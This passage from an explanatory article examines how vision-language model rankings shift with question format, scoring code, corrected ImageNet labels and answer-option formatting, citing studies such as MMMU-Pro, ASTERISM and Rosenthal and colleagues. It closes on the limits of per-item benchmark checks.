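MMMU-Pro's results are similar to MMGist's when the questions stay in typed form. Of the 22 models Yue and colleagues list, none moved more than two places between MMMU and the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly passed GPT-4o for first place.

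Rankings changed more when the whole question was inside the picture. VILA-1.5-40B fell from 12th to 21st, and LLaVA-OneVision-72B fell five places. VILA scored 35.9% when the questions were typed and 14.1% when they were in the picture, just above the 12.4% expected from guessing. Difficulty in reading the text doesn't fully explain such falls. LLaVA-OneVision-72B copied out the pictured questions with 87.8% accuracy, about the same as InternVL2-Llama3-76B (88.1%), but answered only 24.0% of them correctly, compared with 38.0% for InternVL2.

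Putting the question in the picture tests an additional skill, so these drops are not evidence that the old ranking was wrong for the skill it measured. They do affect the ranking people quote, because the official MMMU-Pro score averages the scores on the typed and pictured versions.

### The same answers under different scoring code

ASTERISM scored the same replies from 21 models to eight benchmarks twice, once with each benchmark's official code and once with its own scorer. Accuracy on a single benchmark changed by up to 17.5 points. In the worst case, 25 of the 210 pairs of models swapped order.

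That is 12% of the pairs, compared with 4% when MMGist dropped two thirds of its items. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 12% is for the worst single benchmark and the 4% is for an average over 18 benchmarks, which makes the ranking more stable. Still, the 12% arose without any change to the items or the models.

Official scorers rejected some plainly correct replies. One question asks for the title of a cited work, and its answer key contains a curly apostrophe. The official code requires an exact match, so it rejects the same title with a straight apostrophe. Another question asks for the year something was founded, but its key is the full date, so a model that gives the year gets no credit. Such faults can change the rankings because their effect on each model's score depends on how it punctuates and phrases its answers. ASTERISM's own scorer agreed with a human annotator,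 who had not seen its decisions, on 599 of 600 replies.

### Correcting ImageNet

The clearest evidence that wrong answer keys lower some models' scores more than others' comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Its validation set has 50,000 images with one label each, and image-recognition researchers still report their models' accuracy on the 2012 labels.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators label the whole set again. They marked every category that a viewer notices at once. About 12% of the old labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images belong to more than one category and 3.8% belong to none. The researchers then scored ten models on both sets of labels, leaving out the images without a valid category. Five of the ten, with accuracy in per cent:

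| Model | Kind of model | Old labels | New labels | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Classifier trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.33 | 91.38 | +0.05 |
| EffNetV2 | Classifier trained on ImageNet's labels | 87.07 | 88.23 | +1.16 |
| SigLIP2-g | Matches images to text | 86.74 | 88.99 | +2.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | Vision-language model | 72.54 | 77.64 | +5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | Vision-language model | 70.95 | 77.04 | +6.09 |

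All three vision-language models gained between 5.1 and 6.1 points, and no supervised classifier gained more than 1.2. The classifiers probably gained less because they had learned from training labels with the same systematic errors as the test labels. If annotators regularly gave one kind of snake the name of another, a classifier learned to do the same and was marked correct on the old test, while a vision-language model that named the snake correctly was marked wrong.

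Results on the images with a single valid category support this explanation. Where the old label was right, EVA-02 scored 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 80.9%. On the 2,763 images where the old label was wrong, GPT-5.4 scored 46.1% and EVA-02 scored 35.6%.

The overall order still changed little. No vision-language model overtook a classifier, although the gap between EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 narrowed from 18.8 points to 13.7. EffNetV2 fell from third to fifth as two image-text models passed it. Four of the 45 pairs of models swapped order, and the models in each of those pairs had been within about two points of each other.

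Two features of the new labels probably exaggerate the gains. The new scoring accepts any of an image's valid categories, so it is more lenient than the old scoring for every model. The annotators could also see other models' suggestions, which come from vision-language models in a second pass that is still under way. If the annotators relied on these suggestions in doubtful cases, the new labels moved closer to the answers such models give.

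An earlier study of ImageNet found a much larger reversal, but only on part of the data. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, corrected the labels that a majority of five online workers agreed were wrong. The ranking of 34 models on the whole set stayed largely the same. On only the images whose labels had been corrected, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

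These images were 2.9% of the set, too few to matter overall. Northcutt and colleagues then removed correctly labelled images at random to raise that share. At about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. This is the crossing point *x*\*, which exists because ResNet-50 did better on the ordinary images and ResNet-18 did better on the mislabelled ones.

Some of the reversal, in which ResNet-50 rose to second place, probably comes from how the errors were found. Suspect images were picked out using ResNet-50's predictions, and a label counted as correctable when the workers preferred the alternative that this method proposed. The corrected label was often one that ResNet-50 already favoured, which would help ResNet-50 and similar networks on these images.

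### Letters, brackets and commas

Changing the format of the answer options can change model rankings even when the items are sound, the key is correct and the scorer is careful. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven open models on five benchmarks in 48 formats, which combined four ways of naming the options (A, a, 1 or I), four kinds of punctuation around the name, and three separators between options (a line break, a comma or a semicolon). They scored every format with circular evaluation.

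On A-OKVQA, a benchmark of general-knowledge questions about photographs, LLaVA-OneVision moved from second-lowest to first when the format of the answer options changed. One format used lower-case letters in double brackets, with each option on its own line, and the other used capital letters with full stops, with the options separated by commas. The model's accuracy differed by nearly 50 points between the two. Rankings changed less on MMBench and V\*, where the top model stayed first while the lower places shifted, and least on HRBench-4K, a set of questions about high-resolution images.

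Rosenthal and colleagues attribute much of this to how language models split their input into short pieces called tokens. Some models split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the letter A never appears as its own token, even though the model has to answer with that letter. In formats with this problem, average accuracy was 43.4 points lower for LLaVA-1.5, 30.6 lower for LLaVA-OneVision and 18.3 lower for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4 did slightly better in those formats. Gemma-3 never merges the letter with the bracket, and its scores varied least. MMMU and MMMU-Pro both use the "(A)" style, so their standard format handicaps only some models.

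Most of the seven models are from 2024 or early 2025, and a drop of 40 points is unlikely in a strong model of 2026. Smaller effects persisted in newer and larger models. These are accuracies on V\* over the 48 formats, in per cent:

| Model | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.7 | 77.4 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.9 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 57.2 | 59.7 | 61.4 |
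| GPT-5.2-mini | 67.6 | 70.1 | 71.8 |

The smaller Qwen model beat the larger one in seven of the 48 formats. GPT-5.2-mini beat GPT-5.2-nano in all of them, because changing the format could not reverse a ten-point lead. But a range of about four points across formats is larger than many of the leads that developers announce. On V\*'s 191 questions, four points is about eight answers.

Removing the options altogether, so that the models had to answer in their own words, changed the order more. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.67 on V\*, 0.52 on HRBench-4K and 0.09 on A-OKVQA. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 0.09 means that nearly half of the pairs swapped. A language model from the same family as some of the models tested graded the free answers, which may have affected the result.

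Prompt wording also affects scores. On MMMU-Pro's ten-option questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7% when asked for a direct answer and 55.0% when asked to reason step by step. Other models gained little from step-by-step reasoning, and VILA-1.5-40B did worse. Yue and colleagues report each model's better result, which is a reasonable estimate of what it can do. Using the direct prompt for every model would change the rankings.

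Rosenthal and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders state the exact format, check that the option letters remain separate tokens, and also report results without options. They tried choosing the best format for each model on one benchmark and reusing it on the others, which prevented the worst failures but did not reliably improve scores. A laboratory comparing two models with similar scores could run both in several formats and report the range, though this would take several times as much computing.

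### What checking items cannot show

A builder can verify every item in a benchmark and still be wrong about what the benchmark measures. For example, a benchmark could have 1,000 flawless chart questions, 900 about bar charts and 100 about scatter plots. If one model gets 90% of the bar chart questions and 40% of the scatter plot questions, and another gets 80% of each, the first model wins by 85% to 80%. If half of the questions were about scatter plots, it would lose by 65% to 80%. Double annotation, text-only tests and audits would pass both versions because they check items one at a time. Choosing between the versions requires deciding what "reading charts" includes, and in what proportions.

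Filtering can distort those proportions even when the builder got them right. MMGist kept 96.0% of the items from ZeroBench and 15.7% of those from MMMU. If MMMU's losses were spread evenly across subjects, a university subject with 30 questions would keep fewer than five, too few to represent pharmacy or music. Choosing items for how well they separate models can cause a similar problem. The DatologyAI team notes that its method has no rule against redundancy, so it could in principle fill a subset with near-copies of one good question.

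A category may also test less than its name suggests. Across 26 models, scores on DatBench's "general" category correlated with scores on charts (0.90) and mathematics (0.76). The team concludes that benchmarks such as MMBench and MMMU-Pro mainly test reasoning. A model can be strong in such reasoning and weak elsewhere. R-4B had the highest mathematics score of the models tested (43.4%) and the lowest spatial reasoning score (11.4%). The team also interprets some negative correlations, such as −0.29 between locating objects and understanding documents, as signs of a conflict between skills, but with 26 models a correlation that small could easily be due to chance.

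Sound items also don't guarantee that a result carries over to practical use. Someone who photographs a diagram and asks about it doesn't supply four possible answers. When the DatologyAI team removed the answer options from AI2D's questions about school diagrams, the model that had scored highest with the options lost nearly 35 points. Yuan and colleagues write that MMGist's scores should not be taken to mean that a model is ready for deployment, and that the ranking may change with other prompts. Volkov and colleagues warn that a cleaner benchmark may give people unwarranted confidence, since ImageNet's photographs still date from 2012 and some don't show what the objects look like today.

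Finding out whether a benchmark score predicts performance in use takes a separate study. A hospital choosing between five models could collect its own scans and its doctors' real questions, have specialists answer them, and compare how the models rank on these questions with how they rank on a published benchmark. If the rankings differ by more than sampling error would explain, the benchmark is a poor guide for that hospital, even if its answer key is entirely correct.
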